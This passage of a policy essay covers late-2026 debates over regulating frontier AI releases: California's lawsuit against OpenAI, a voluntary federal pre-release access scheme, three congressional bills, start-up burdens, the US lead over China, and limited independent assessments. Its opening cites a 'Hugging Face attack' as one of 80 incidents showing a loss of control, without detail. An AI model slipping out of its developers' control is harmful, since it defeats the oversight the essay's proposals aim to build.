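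Prosecutors also act afterwards. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A win for the state could make other developers more careful, but it may take years, and models will have changed completely by then.

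### Federal practice and proposed bills

No general US law governs the release of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. That month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

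The order applies before release but binds only the companies that cooperate. Export controls bind companies regardless, but in Anthropic's case they came three days after the launch. Together they are a poor way to remove the penalty for waiting, because a company can't tell how long it will have to wait or whether the government will ask the same of its rivals. In November the administration was also refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information, a technology news outlet.

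In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would give the regulator those powers without setting binding federal safety standards. Trahan has revised the bill, and Congress has not passed it.
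- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. It is not law either.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

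Of the three, the MONITOR Act would do most to remove the penalty for waiting before release, because no company could sell an advanced model without approval, even while a rival was still waiting for its own. But if the regulator had to answer within a fixed number of days, its staff could face the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers, who approved riskier drugs just before their deadlines. Without a deadline, companies might wait for months because the regulator was short of staff.

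Companies have asked for federal rules but disagree about what should happen to state ones. OpenAI wants mandatory national requirements based on capability, and in the meantime supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further. He also opposed weakening existing liability, arguing that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone.

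### Who gains from a common rule

Established companies may write the rules to suit themselves, a complaint that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made about Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents "close the club behind them", and that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

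The existing laws partly address this by exempting smaller companies, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work. Reports cost a company with billions in revenue very little. A mandatory wait is harder on newcomers. During a 60-day wait, OpenAI or Anthropic can continue to sell its previous model, while a start-up with one product earns nothing and still has to pay its staff. Exempting start-ups would avoid this, but the rule would then not cover a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the risk better than one based on revenue, although Anthropic found such thresholds hard to measure. Le Pogam's concern about officials applies much more strongly to a power to approve every release than to a fixed wait that is the same for everyone.

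### Rivals outside the rule

A shared waiting period doesn't protect companies from competitors it doesn't cover. In his essay, Amodei estimated that American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and the waiting period adds two months to the time American companies take to produce each new generation of models. If Chinese developers aren't delayed, they will catch up after four or five generations.

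This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend partly on American models, because they would then slow down too. Amodei proposes pairing the wait with stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, blocks on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, better protection of model parameters, and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. Neither can show how large the lead is or how quickly export controls would lengthen it, so how long American companies can wait without losing it is partly a guess. The same is true of any pause by a single country.

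The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers open-weight models, but exempts many of them from some documentation duties. The most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, don't get this exemption. A regulator can fine a Chinese developer that does business in Europe, but can do little about one that publishes its model's parameters online and sells nothing there. Europeans can still download that model as soon as it is released.

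### Tests that nobody can fail

Mowshowitz mainly doubts mandatory testing because a company can comply without making a serious effort. The large laboratories already test their models and bring in outsiders, so a law requiring this would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that would stop xAI or Meta from complying only on paper if they chose to.

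The first embedded assessments give some support to this concern. OpenAI and other companies had agreed to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the arrangement was narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

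A fixed waiting period is harder to turn into a formality than a test, because anyone can check a date, but it doesn't guarantee that the company learns anything. An evidence standard requires the company to learn something, but someone has to judge the evidence, and a company that controls the evidence can influence the judgement. The laws proposed so far would need both a waiting period and an evidence standard, along with an outside body that can refuse release.

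OpenAI's proposal for common standards shows how difficult the measurement would be. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores to start the process, but they come from internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them.
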